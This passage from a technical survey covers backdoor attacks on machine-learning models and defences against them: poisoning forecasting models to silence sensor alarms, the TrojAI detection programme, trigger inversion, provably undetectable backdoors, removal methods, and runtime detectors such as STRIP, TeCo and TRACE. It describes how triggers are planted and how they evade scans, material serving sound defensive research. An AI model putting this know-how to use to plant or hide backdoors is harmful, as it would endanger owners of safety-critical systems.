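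An attacker can hide an incident from the limit alarm fairly easily, since any forecast below the limit keeps the alarm silent. To hide a leak from the difference alarm, the attacker has to make the forecast match the readings the leak will produce, which requires the same advance knowledge as the poisoning by Kravchik and colleagues. The two alarms together are therefore harder to silence than either one alone, although one false forecast can set off both.

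The forecasting attacks below measured how far a trigger changed the forecast, but did not test a complete alarm system.

### Planting a false forecast

*BACKTIME* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first backdoor attack on models that forecast several channels at once. These models learn from one long record, in which later readings serve as the correct answers for earlier ones, rather than from separate labels as image models usually do. Attackers insert a trigger into the record and, directly after it, the pattern they want the model to forecast.

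In the main tests, the models used 12 time steps to forecast the next 12. The trigger lasted four steps and the false pattern seven. Lin and colleagues poisoned 30% of the channels, and 3% of the time steps served as starting points for the poisoning. They chose the steps that an unpoisoned model forecast worst, because an earlier test had shown that poisoning worked better there.

The attack can change more than 3% of the record because each insertion overwrites 11 steps. It can alter up to a third of the readings in the poisoned channels and a tenth of all readings. With these settings, each insertion also overlaps 34 training examples, because each example starts one step after the last.

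The table gives the average absolute error for three forecasting models, in the units of each data set. A smaller distance from the false pattern means a stronger attack.

| Data | Distance from false pattern, honest | Distance from false pattern, backdoored | Ordinary error, honest | Ordinary error, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03, road traffic | 35.6 | 17.5 | 17.3 | 18.2 |
| PEMS04, road traffic | 46.8 | 26.2 | 24.3 | 22.6 |
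| PEMS08, road traffic | 40.7 | 21.5 | 19.3 | 19.7 |
| Weather | 94.4 | 15.5 | 12.8 | 8.4 |
| ETTm1, electricity | 2.58 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.14 |

On most of the data, the backdoored models' forecasts were about half as far from the false pattern as the clean models' forecasts, and on the weather data they were much closer. The backdoor barely reduced accuracy when the trigger was absent. But Lin and colleagues gave the clean models inputs without the trigger, so the table doesn't show how much the trigger would have changed a clean model's forecasts.

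### False patterns that start later

In BackTime, the false pattern starts immediately after the trigger and at the same moment in every poisoned channel. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, January 2026) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose a different starting time for each channel. The form of the trigger determines where in the forecast the model puts the false pattern.

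The model produces the false forecast as soon as it reads the trigger, but the event it wrongly predicts is set for later. An investigator who looks only at the readings just before the predicted event could therefore miss the trigger. The forecast that the model issued right after the trigger would show the whole false pattern.

The paper describes an attacker who tampers with traffic data at about 18:00 to create false predictions for one road an hour later and for other roads two and a half hours later. The tests covered much shorter delays. The seven-step pattern had to fit into a 12-step forecast, so it could start at most five steps late, which is 25 minutes when readings come every five minutes.

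*The Target Betrays the Trigger* (Obioma, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) retested both attacks and added the missing comparison with models that had no planted trigger. It counted an attack as successful when the forecast was closer to the false pattern than to what really happened. The table gives averages over five data sets and six forecasting models.

| Model and input | BackTime | Delayed attack |
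|---|---|---|
| Backdoored, with trigger | 79.5% | 54.0% |
| Backdoored, without trigger | 15.1% | 35.5% |
| Honest, with trigger | 23.0% | 48.9% |
| Honest, without trigger | 11.5% | 28.2% |

BackTime's trigger raised the success rate by 64 points on the backdoored models and by less than 12 on the clean ones, so BackTime clearly planted a backdoor. The delayed attack's trigger raised the rate by about 19 points on the backdoored models and 21 on the clean ones. In these tests, the delayed attack therefore worked mostly like an evasion attack, and replacing the model with a clean one would have helped little.

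### Long-range forecasts

BackTime and the delayed attack cover only 12 steps. Xiang and colleagues extended such attacks to forecasts of up to 720 steps, or 30 days of hourly readings. Their attacker trains the model for its owner and can change the loss function but not the architecture. A short trigger normally loses its influence over a long forecast, so they placed it in the channels and at the times that most affect the target channel. Someone who tampers with one meter could therefore falsify the forecast for another.

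In tests of 96-step forecasts across six models and seven data sets, the average distance from the false pattern was 0.288 for BadTime, 57% lower than BackTime's 0.673. Clean models without a trigger scored about 0.72, so BackTime had little effect at this forecast length. The comparison favours BadTime because BackTime's attacker can only alter data. The average error on ordinary inputs rose by less than 1%.

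The false pattern filled the first 55% of each forecast, so it covered only 396 of the 720 steps in the longest test. In that test, the distance between the model's forecast and the attacker's version was 0.505, compared with 0.960 for a clean model. The attack still had a large effect, but the forecast followed the pattern less closely than at 96 steps, where the distance was 0.336.

Among the repairs that Xiang and colleagues tried, only fine-tuning on half of the original training data removed the backdoor almost entirely. An owner who outsources training to save computing time may not want to fine-tune on that much data, but doing so may be worthwhile if the model controls an important alarm.

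### Training on the most reliable readings

*TIMEGUARD* (Nguyen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted 13 existing defences to forecasting models and found that most worked poorly. Several examine a whole training example at once, so the clean channels outweigh the poisoned ones. Others rely on the training loss falling unusually fast on poisoned examples, as it often does for images. In forecasting, the loss on clean and poisoned examples became similar within a few passes through the data.

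Checks on live inputs did no better. STRIP and two similar methods were hardly better than guessing, and STRIP took 278 seconds to process 200 road traffic inputs, compared with 2.5 seconds for the forecasting model alone.

TimeGuard, which the team published in May 2026, judges each channel separately during training. It begins with a small set of examples that pass two tests:

- A second model can work out the earlier readings from the later ones. A planted pattern makes this harder, because the attacker links the trigger to the pattern only in the forward direction.
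- The example does not closely resemble many others. Poisoned examples tend to form tight groups because they contain similar triggers and patterns.

The forecasting model trains on this set first. TimeGuard then gradually adds examples that have a low loss and few close neighbours, up to half of the data. The owner does not need a dataset known to be clean, but training took 58% longer on average.

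| Attack on PEMS03 | Distance from false pattern, no defence | Best earlier defence | TimeGuard | Ordinary error, no defence | Ordinary error, TimeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed random trigger | 17.8 | 54.7 | 104.7 | 17.6 | 17.9 |
| FreqBack, a trigger designed from the data's frequencies | 14.7 | 26.0 | 57.8 | 17.6 | 17.6 |
| BackTime | 14.2 | 22.4 | 39.3 | 17.6 | 18.0 |

A larger distance between the forecast and the attacker's pattern is better for the defender, and TimeGuard's was on average 1.96 times that of the best earlier defence. But a forecast can be far from the attacker's pattern and still be wrong. In the BackTime study, normal forecasts on the same data were about 36 away from the pattern, so a distance of 105 suggests that the random trigger still badly disturbed the model.

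Nguyen and colleagues report that TimeGuard keeps the ordinary error within 5% of the undefended model's. That holds for the road traffic data in the table, but on ETTm1 the error rose by 8% with the random trigger and 14% with BackTime. TimeGuard was also barely better than the best earlier defence against BackTime on that data set.

### Looking for repeated patterns

SafeTime, a defence that Obioma and colleagues published in November 2026, searches the training record for the false patterns that follow triggers instead of the triggers themselves. An attacker can disguise a trigger in many ways, but the record must still contain the false patterns for the model to learn them.

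For models trained with a squared-error loss, the researchers proved that

change in the forecast = average of (planted continuation − natural continuation),

where the average covers the cases in which a given triggered input occurs. Suppose the natural continuation of a tank level after a certain input is 70% and the planted ones average 78%. The trained model will then forecast 78%. If the attacker varies the planted values at random around 70%, the variations cancel out and the model learns nothing false. The planted continuations therefore need something in common, and a defender can look for it.

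Lin and colleagues searched their poisoned records with two general anomaly detectors, which did little better than guessing. Each planted pattern looked ordinary on its own. But Obioma and colleagues compared the patterns with one another and found a typical correlation of 1.000 between copies. In the traffic and weather data, natural readings taken at the same time on successive days had a correlation of only 0.19 to 0.40.

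SafeTime first finds movements that are unusual for their time of day. To avoid flagging an ordinary rush hour, it then checks whether these movements are more alike than readings from the same time on other days. It uses the unsuspicious channels to estimate what each suspicious channel should have read, and trains the model with those estimates as the correct answers. The triggers stay in the record, but the model learns that normal readings follow them.

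| Defence | BackTime success | Delayed attack success | Change in ordinary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.5% | 54.0% | – |
| TimeGuard | 31.1% | 55.1% | +3.9% and +6.2% |
| SafeTime | 13.8% | 32.0% | −8.0% and −3.9% |

With SafeTime, both success rates were slightly lower than those of the undefended models without any trigger. The ordinary error fell because the poisoning had made the forecasts worse. Obioma and colleagues were testing their own defence, though they used TimeGuard's official code and settings. They also tested SafeTime against attackers who knew exactly how it works, and it still found 351 of 352 poisoned channels.

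SafeTime needs enough clean, related channels. It wrongly flagged 8 of 21 channels in the clean weather data, which raised the average forecasting error by 4.4%. When the researchers poisoned the same data with another attack, DEBA-MTS, SafeTime wrongly flagged nine channels, which contributed to a rise in the ordinary error from 10.1 to 30.3. An owner with only a few sensors should compare forecasts before and after the repair.

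SafeTime can also miss a backdoor that affects only one channel. Obioma and colleagues point out that an attacker who uses such a backdoor must leave all the other channels alone. But one channel may be enough to silence a particular alarm, such as a tank-level alarm.

Both defences require the owner to control training, so they offer no protection if a dishonest contractor trains the model, as in BadTime. They were also designed for forecasting models, and neither paper tested its defence on a reconstruction alarm.

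## Checking a model before it is put into use

A company that buys a trained model may receive only the weights and a few sample inputs. It then can't inspect the training data, and ordinary accuracy tests are very unlikely to include the trigger. The TrojAI programme studied what such a buyer can still find out.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA announced the programme in 2019 and started it in 2020. Teams led by Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, SRI International and Peraton built detectors, while NIST and three other laboratories made the models and scored the results. According to Reese and colleagues, these laboratories trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models classified images, detected objects, processed text, recognised malware, monitored network traffic or steered simulated robots. The smallest had only a few layers, and the largest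 were language models with 9 billion weights.

For most rounds, the testers divided the models into three sets. They published the training set and kept the test and holdout sets secret. Each team submitted its detector as a single file, and NIST ran it on its own computers without an internet connection. The detector returned the probability that each model contained a backdoor. Because teams could submit about twice a day, they could have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error. The testers used the holdout set to check for this and found no sign of it in the image round they examined.

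At first, the main score was cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the correct answer). A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and the early target was half of that. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply, because a detector that gives a clean model a 99% chance of having a backdoor adds 4.6 to the sum being averaged. Teams therefore spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme answers.

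The programme later switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC). This is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

### Unusual statistics in the weights

Weight analysis means searching a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. A team from the University of California San Diego used the last layer of a classifier, which has one row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every kind of input to one class, a much wider range of features has to count toward that class than toward the others, and its row often has an unusually large sum.

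Suppose the five rows of a small classifier add up to 3.8, 4.0, 4.1, 4.4 and 9.7. Dixon's Q test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbour by the whole range:

Q = (9.7 − 4.4) / (9.7 − 3.8) = 0.90.

For five values from a normal distribution, a Q above about 0.71 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so the fifth class is worth investigating. This test suits triggers that affect every class. A trigger that only makes the model read stop signs as speed limit signs may not change the sum enough for the test to detect it.

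Most teams used many statistics at once. For each layer, the ICSI team calculated the smallest, largest and average weight, the spread of the weights, and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. A second, much simpler model then learned to use these numbers to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

The second model needs reference models of both kinds because none of the statistics is suspicious on its own. A spread of 0.04 may be normal for one design and unusual for another. If the supplier started from a public model, a defender can subtract the public weights from the supplier's weights and examine only what the supplier changed.

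Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare because the order of their neurons is arbitrary, so two networks can behave identically with their weights in different orders. One team sorted the weights by size to address this. On small networks that recognize handwritten digits, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87. On ResNet models from a TrojAI image round, which all started from pre-trained weights, it lowered the AUC from 1.0 to 0.80, probably because their neurons were already in matching order.

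Weight analysis is fast. ICSI's detector checked all the test models in a round on PDF malware in about ten minutes, with an AUC of 0.99. But its accuracy fell when the team used larger models with the same data and type of trigger. In a large network, a backdoor can be spread over many tiny weight changes, none of which stands out. A larger network also produces more weight statistics, so the detector needs more reference models to learn which statistics matter.

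Even a correct result gives the buyer only a probability. It doesn't reveal the trigger, so the buyer has little evidence to show the supplier.

### Reconstructing the trigger

Trigger inversion searches for a small pattern that makes the model give one particular answer for many different inputs. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Django*, write the usual search as

minimise over m and p: average of L(f(x′), target) + β × (sum of m), with x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p.

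Here x is a clean picture and p is the pattern. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, where 0 keeps the original pixel and 1 replaces it with the pattern. The loss L is small when the model f gives the target answer for the altered picture x′. The second term penalises large masks, and β sets how heavily.

The search starts with a random mask and pattern and improves them in small steps, much as training improves a model's weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the input changes. The defender repeats the search for every possible target class, or for every pair of original and target classes if the trigger may work only on inputs from one class.

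With enough changed pixels, almost any picture can be turned into almost any class, so the existence of a pattern proves nothing. The defender has to ask whether one pattern is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse, the method that Salmi and Bogucka tried on radio signals, compares each size with the median:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median).

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical camera above a recycling belt.

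| Target answer | Smallest pattern found, in pixels | Distance from the median of 96 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 96 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Paper | 104 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Metal | 88 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Plastic | 21 | 75 | 6.3 |
| Card | 110 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Wood | 99 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Textiles | 93 | 3 | 0.3 |

The median distance is 8, so the denominator is 11.9. "Plastic" scores 6.3, far above the usual limit of 2, and the defender has a 21-pixel pattern to test on more pictures. If the smallest pattern for "plastic" had been 70 pixels, its score would have been 2.2. That would be weak evidence, because plastic waste varies so much in colour and shape that a clean model might also accept a fairly small pattern as plastic.

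The search takes a lot of computing because each ordered pair of classes needs its own search, and twenty classes make 380 pairs. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts developed K-Arm, which repeatedly picks the most promising class and works on it for a while. According to Reese and colleagues, K-Arm cut scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with two well-known earlier methods.

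Ex-Ray reduces false alarms by checking whether a suspected trigger affects the same neurons as the ordinary differences between the original class and the target class. If it does, the suspected trigger probably imitates real features of the target class.

Trigger inversion works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same. TrojAI also used colour filters that changed the whole picture, and a search for small patches is poorly suited to finding these. Some later methods therefore search for changes in the network's internal features or in the picture's frequencies. Attackers can also train a model so that the usual step-by-step search is less likely to find the trigger.

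### Results on images and network traffic

In the four image classification rounds of 2020 and 2021, the best trigger inversion methods had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93. The next table compares the best reported results of both approaches in later rounds.

| Round | Trigger inversion, AUC | Weight analysis, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
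| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

According to the final report's summary, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models got larger. Results from the second object detection round support this, but weight analysis did better in the September 2022 image round. That round had 288 training models of only three designs, which is close to ideal for weight analysis because it depends on reference models.

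The network traffic result matters most for owners of telemetry models. With an AUC of about 0.7, a detector rates a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one in about 30% of comparisons. The teams had only 48 training models in this round, so the low score may be due as much to that small number as to the difficulty of finding backdoors in network traffic models.

Good results in one round often didn't carry over to the next. When the testers ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other rounds, several that had done well in their own round did poorly. Combining detectors helped. In the December 2020 round, a combination of 17 detectors from three teams had a cross-entropy of 0.148, about 0.08 better than a combination of detectors from the best single team. A combination of only five did almost as well.

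A buyer also has to consider how rare backdoors are. Suppose a detector finds 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In TrojAI, where half the models had backdoors, nine out of ten flags would be correct. If only one in 1,000 downloaded models has a backdoor, the same detector would flag about 110 clean models for each backdoored one it finds. In that case, a flag is a reason to inspect the model more closely, and a recovered trigger that the buyer can test is more useful than a high probability alone.

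The test models also had strong backdoors. Reese estimated in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'* that attacks on some of the models succeeded 90% to 95% of the time. An attacker who needs only an occasional error could plant a weaker backdoor. These results don't show how often the detectors would find one.

### Searching through thousands of boxes

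An object detector such as SSD produces 8,732 candidate boxes for every picture. Shen and colleagues found that a real trigger affects only some of the boxes near an object, so trigger inversion fails if it simply searches for a pattern that changes all of them.

In one backdoored detector, 84 boxes surrounded the object, and the planted trigger changed the label of only about ten. The others hardly reacted, but they dominated the average loss that guided the search for a trigger pattern. The loss therefore stayed high, and the search never found an effective pattern.

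Triggers that make objects vanish are hard to find by searching for a pattern that gives a low average loss. In one detector, 85% of the boxes near the object already counted as background without any trigger, so the average loss was low even when the pattern had not hidden a single object. A simple adaptation of Neural Cleanse to object detection correctly identified whether a hidden trigger was present in only 58% of TrojAI's object detectors.

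Django gives each box its own weight in the search. For a box with confidence q in the target class, the loss is roughly

−(overlap with the real object) × g(q) × log q,

where g is a bell-shaped curve. At the start, its peak is at a confidence of 0.1, so the search concentrates on boxes that a small push might flip. The peak and width of the curve change during the search, and boxes that have already flipped count for less. On 168 models of three designs, Django raised the AUC by up to 0.38 compared with six earlier methods. It needed ten clean pictures per class and covered wrong labels and vanishing objects.

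*ODSCAN* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) extended trigger inversion to triggers that create false objects or move boxes. When a trigger appears to shift a box to the right, the detector has relabelled the original box as background and a hidden background box as the object. Trigger inversion can therefore search for these two wrong labels.

ODSCAN narrows the search in several steps:

- It uses a few clean pictures to select the pairs of classes that an attacker is most likely to have linked.
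- It places the pattern only on or near existing objects, because a local trigger rarely affects distant ones.
- It starts with all the boxes, then keeps those whose confidence in the target class rises most.
- It allows only polygons as patterns, because some backdoors respond to the exact trigger and nothing similar.

In its last step, ODSCAN checks how often the pattern fools the detector and how confident the detector is in the false result. The success rate alone is not enough, because a patch can sometimes fool a detector with no hidden trigger more than half the time.

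In the February 2023 round, ODSCAN had an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.763 for the next best method, and took about seven minutes per model. The earlier object detection round allowed ten minutes per model, but existing tools such as Neural Cleanse would have needed 50 hours on average.

These results depend on ODSCAN searching for polygons, which was the shape of TrojAI's triggers for object detectors. Assuming a polygon trigger is reasonable for a sticker on a sign, but less so for scene-wide backdoors, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that a search for local triggers can miss.

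### Natural triggers in clean models

A search for small trigger patterns can also find them in a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues describe three studies of these natural triggers, and the studies support weaker conclusions than the report's summary suggests.

One study looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had wrongly flagged. In nine of the first 12 rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models. They often had more training against evasion attacks, or came from one particular data set, but neither pattern held in every round. The testers could not tell whether these models contained natural triggers or the detectors had all made the same mistake.

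Another study searched directly for patches that fooled the image classifiers of September 2022. On clean models, small patches on a road sign acted as natural triggers and caused errors, but none worked more than 80% of the time, while planted triggers almost always worked. Plain black patches and random noise usually had much less effect than the optimised patches, so the patch's content mattered as well as its size. The testers concluded that natural triggers had probably not distorted the programme's scores.

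In the backdoored models, the search also happened to find patches that acted like the planted triggers. Among patches that worked more than 80% of the time on a class with a planted trigger, 73% produced the same wrong label as that trigger, and many of them looked like it too.

The remaining study used a model that recognises types of buildings and sites in satellite pictures. Its error rate for military facilities differed by about 14 standard errors between pictures taken from 8:00 to 9:00 and those taken at other times. The researchers tried many time windows and reported the most extreme one, which exaggerates the figure. Chance alone is still unlikely to explain so large a difference, but the pictures from that hour may show different sites, so the time itself may not be the cause.

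The report's hypothetical example is easier to exploit. Schools often have a football pitch and military bases rarely do, so a model may learn to treat a pitch as a sign of a school. The model could then mistake a base that builds a pitch for a school, without anyone altering the model or its data.

Trigger inversion can find a pattern that makes a model fail, but it can't show whether someone planted the trigger or it arose naturally in training. The buyer of a safety system may not need to know, since a pattern that reliably makes the model miss pedestrians is unacceptable either way. An investigator who has to decide whether a supplier acted dishonestly needs other evidence, such as the training data or the record of errors.

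### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any efficient test, provided that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. An efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. They gave two kinds of construction, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of inspection.

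The more general construction works for any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify. The attacker adds a component that treats fine details of the input as a signature on the rest of the input, and changes the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. A tester without the key has practically no chance of producing a valid signature, so tests are very unlikely to reveal a difference from the original model. Someone who can examine the network could still find the added component.

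The stronger construction resists detection by a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of network in which the first layer's weights are random and only the last layer is trained. A dishonest trainer draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution that hides a secret direction. A small change to any input in that direction then flips the answer. Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors, which is at least as hard as certain lattice problems used in cryptography. A similar construction for another simple network relies instead on the assumption that finding a sparse pattern in noisy data is hard.

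The proofs would no longer guarantee anything if someone found a fast way to solve these problems. They also apply only to a trainer who chooses the random weights or rebuilds the model. Someone who only poisons data doesn't control the training procedure, so they can't hide a secret in its random numbers. The theorem therefore doesn't show that backdoors made by poisoning are undetectable, or that a defender can find every poisoned model. TrojAI's detectors found many of these backdoors.

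The triggers in these constructions are also exact changes to the input numbers. A camera's noise and compression would very likely corrupt a signature, so the construction suits an attacker who can edit the data between the sensor and the model better than one who puts a sticker in the camera's view.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to deep networks that the supplier has scrambled to hide how they work, but it requires a stronger cryptographic assumption. The noise-masked weight edits by Choudhary and colleagues are a more practical step towards undetectable backdoors.

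In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without being able to detect it. Their method queries the model on many related inputs and combines the answers. It works only if the correct answers at least approximately follow a simple mathematical rule, which we can't assume for pictures of a street.

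### Removing a backdoor

In its last year, TrojAI also ran rounds on removal. A good repair has to stop the trigger from working without damaging the model, so the testers multiplied two ratios:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) / (attack success before) × (accuracy after) / (accuracy before).

Suppose a repair lowers attack success from 95% to 10% and clean accuracy from 94% to 90%. Its fidelity is 0.895 × 0.957, or about 0.86, which is a good score even though the trigger still works 10% of the time.

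The teams tried several ways of changing the weights:

- Pruning removes neurons that seem to serve the backdoor.
- Selective amnesia retrains the model on clean pictures with random labels until it has forgotten both its task and the backdoor, then teaches it the task again with correct labels.
- Another method replaces the last layer with fixed, evenly spaced weights and retrains the rest on a small amount of clean data.
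- Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model to imitate the old one on clean inputs. Reese told SIGNAL Media that it was "a pretty reliable mitigation to remove some of the triggers".

In the image round of June 2024, a simple form of pruning left the trigger still working 24% of the time, and accuracy was only 71% on the backdoored models and 51% on the clean ones. Pruning every model as a precaution could therefore ruin a clean one.

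SRI's method, PSMA, did much better. With it, the trigger worked 7% of the time, and accuracy was 96% on backdoored models and 98% on clean ones. Reese and colleagues give its fidelity as 0.94 in the text and 0.97 in a table. PSMA corrects the model's internal signals while the model processes each input, but it doesn't remove the backdoor from the weights, so the backdoor becomes active again if someone uses the model without PSMA.

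PSMA also needed 300 reference pictures and a training set of 288 models, half of them with known backdoors. An owner of an unusual radar or vibration model would struggle to collect so many models. In a separate test, the trigger worked 18% of the time when the reference pictures came from the right field and 29% when they came from another.

The report calls complete removal unsolved because defenders can't be certain that a repaired model is clean. If they have recovered one trigger, they can check that it no longer works, but there may be others, since TrojAI's models contained up to four. If they haven't recovered any, they can measure only how much accuracy the model lost in the repair. Even if the attack success rate is low after the repair, an attacker may be able to reactivate the backdoor. For a small sensor model, training a new one on trusted data may take less work than trying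 to show that a repaired one is safe.

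## Recognising a triggered input as it arrives

Checks before use can miss a backdoor, and later training can reactivate one. An owner can add a runtime detector, which checks each input, or the model's response to it, during use. The attacker has to present the trigger to activate the backdoor, so a runtime detector doesn't have to search for an unknown trigger as a model scan does. Many runtime detectors need only the model's answers, so they also work when the model runs on a supplier's computers.

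Most detection methods disturb the input and run the model again. The model's answer for a clean image depends on many features, so it usually becomes less certain gradually as the disturbance grows. For a triggered image, the answer depends mainly on the trigger. It hardly changes as long as the trigger remains readable, even when little else in the image is recognisable, but it may change suddenly if the disturbance destroys the trigger.

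Each detector turns this difference into a score and compares the score with a threshold. The AUC here measures how well the score separates triggered inputs from clean inputs, rather than backdoored models from clean models. The false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that the detector flags.

### STRIP: blending the input with others

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency*, call STRIP the first method of this kind that needs no view inside the model. STRIP blends the incoming picture with many clean pictures, one at a time, and runs the model on each blend. It then measures the uncertainty of each answer by its entropy,

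H = −Σ p × log₂ p,

where p is the confidence in a class and the sum covers all classes. H is 0 when the model is certain. With three classes it can't exceed log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

The table shows a hypothetical classifier with the classes "stop", "speed limit" and "warning". The trigger makes it read stop signs as speed limits.

| Blended with | Confidences, clean stop sign | Entropy | Confidences, stop sign with trigger | Entropy |
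|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.49 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Picture 2 | 0.20, 0.70, 0.10 | 1.16 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Picture 3 | 0.60, 0.10, 0.30 | 1.30 | 0.00, 0.99, 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Average | | 1.31 | | 0.17 |

In the first row, the clean entropy is 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485. The trigger keeps the answer at "speed limit" whatever the other picture contains, so the triggered input's average entropy is far lower. The owner can set the threshold from clean inputs, for example at the entropy that only 1% of them fall below.

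STRIP needs the model's confidence for every class and a set of clean images. Liu and colleagues used 100 blends per input, so checking each input took about 100 extra runs of the model.

STRIP fails when blending damages the trigger. On a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUC was 0.79 for BadNets triggers but 0.28 for an attack that computes a different trigger for each picture. An AUC below 0.5 means that triggered pictures tended to score as less suspicious than clean ones. The network also affects the result. On a large transformer with a different set of pictures, STRIP's AUC against the same attack was 0.94.

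### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

Liu and colleagues' TeCo method uses the fact that a trigger may survive one kind of damage but not another. For example, blur might erase a small chequered patch that a change in contrast leaves intact. The features of a real object, however, tend to fade at a similar rate under most kinds of damage.

TeCo applies 15 common corruptions, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at severities from 1 to 5. For each corruption, it records the lowest severity that changes the model's label, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of these numbers.

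Suppose we use only five corruptions and record the severity at which each one first changes the picture's predicted label. For a clean picture, the severities might be 3, 3, 4, 3 and 4, which have a standard deviation of 0.49. For a triggered picture, they might be 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, which have a standard deviation of 2.23. A threshold of 1 would separate the two pictures.

The owner needs only the model's final label, not confidence scores, clean pictures or knowledge of the trigger. The method needs a variety of corruptions, since the average AUC was about 0.94 with all 15 but only 0.54 to 0.78 with a single group of related ones. The number of severities mattered less. The full version needs up to 75 extra runs per picture, while one severity would need 15.

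On traffic signs, TeCo had an average AUC of 0.94 over seven attacks, compared with less than 0.70 for STRIP. With the best threshold for each attack, it flagged 9% of clean signs on one of the two networks and missed 3% of triggered ones. But a defender doesn't know which attack to expect, so can't choose the threshold to suit it. With a fixed threshold of 1, TeCo classified 84% of the pictures correctly on that network.

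### DetectorCleanse and the problem of many boxes

STRIP and TeCo were made for classifiers. An object detector may draw 20 boxes in one picture, of which a trigger affects one.

Chan and colleagues proposed DetectorCleanse for this case, along with their BadDet attacks. It works like STRIP but on each box separately. According to the *Supplementary Material for "Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models"*, the defender blends the contents of every box with 100 samples from clean boxes and averages the entropy. A picture is suspicious if any box has an average below 0.25 or above 0.85. These limits came from 500 clean pictures. If each blend needs its own run, a street scene with eight boxes takes 800 runs.

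The method needs class confidences for each box and a supply of clean objects. Its greater weakness is that it uses different criteria for different attacks, so a defender must know the attack to choose the right one. The method also has no box to blend when the trigger hides an object.

### TRACE: changing the background

*Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, which needs only the boxes, labels and confidences that a detector normally outputs. It runs two tests, one for visible objects and one for hidden ones.

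The visible-object test relies on context. Detectors learn that certain objects appear in certain places. In COCO, about 90% of balls are on sports fields. An attacker usually plants a trigger in many different scenes, so the model learns to recognise it anywhere. When the researchers cut out a dog, a person and a trigger and pasted each onto ten backgrounds, only the trigger's confidence score stayed high across backgrounds on all three detectors they tried.

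Cutting out every object would take too long while the model is in use, so TRACE blends whole background pictures faintly into the input. In one test, each blend was 85% original and 15% background. TRACE then measures how much the model's confidence in each object varies across the blends.

Suppose the confidences for a false person are 0.96, 0.95 and 0.97 on three backgrounds. Their mean is 0.96 and their variance is

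(0² + 0.01² + 0.01²) / 3 = 0.00007.

A real person scores 0.90, 0.60 and 0.75, with a mean of 0.75 and a variance of

(0.15² + 0.15² + 0²) / 3 = 0.015.

The real person's variance is 225 times as large. Actual triggers can vary more than the trigger in this example. In the researchers' test with 50 backgrounds, the trigger's variance was 0.008.

Some ordinary objects, such as stop signs, are also recognised almost anywhere because they always look alike. TRACE compares each object with one reference picture of its class and ignores the object if the two are similar enough. It then uses the remaining object with the lowest variance, so a single suspicious object can make the whole picture suspicious.

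### Why a missing object is harder to check

When a trigger makes the model detect a person who isn't there, the defender can track the confidence of that person's bounding box from one background to the next. This doesn't work when the trigger hides a real person, because there is no box confidence to track and the defender doesn't know where to look.

TRACE therefore needs a second test, which pastes a small picture of a stop sign at many places in the input. It uses a stop sign because detectors recognise stop signs reliably almost anywhere. On a clean picture, the detector's confidence in the sign stays high wherever the sign is. Near a trigger that hides objects, the detector misses the sign too. When the sign covers the trigger completely, the trigger stops working, so the detector finds the sign again and may also find the hidden object.

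As the sign moves across a triggered picture, its confidence score might go from 0.95 to 0.30, back to 0.93 on top of the trigger, down to 0.35 and up to 0.95. TRACE measures how sharply the confidence changes from place to place and whether new objects appear, then calculates the variance of this measure. It samples several random positions at a time instead of moving the sign in tiny steps.

The two tests point in opposite directions. A low variance across backgrounds (v_b) is suspicious, and so is a high variance across sign positions (v_s). TRACE combines them as

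score = S(v_s) − S(v_b), where S(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v)),

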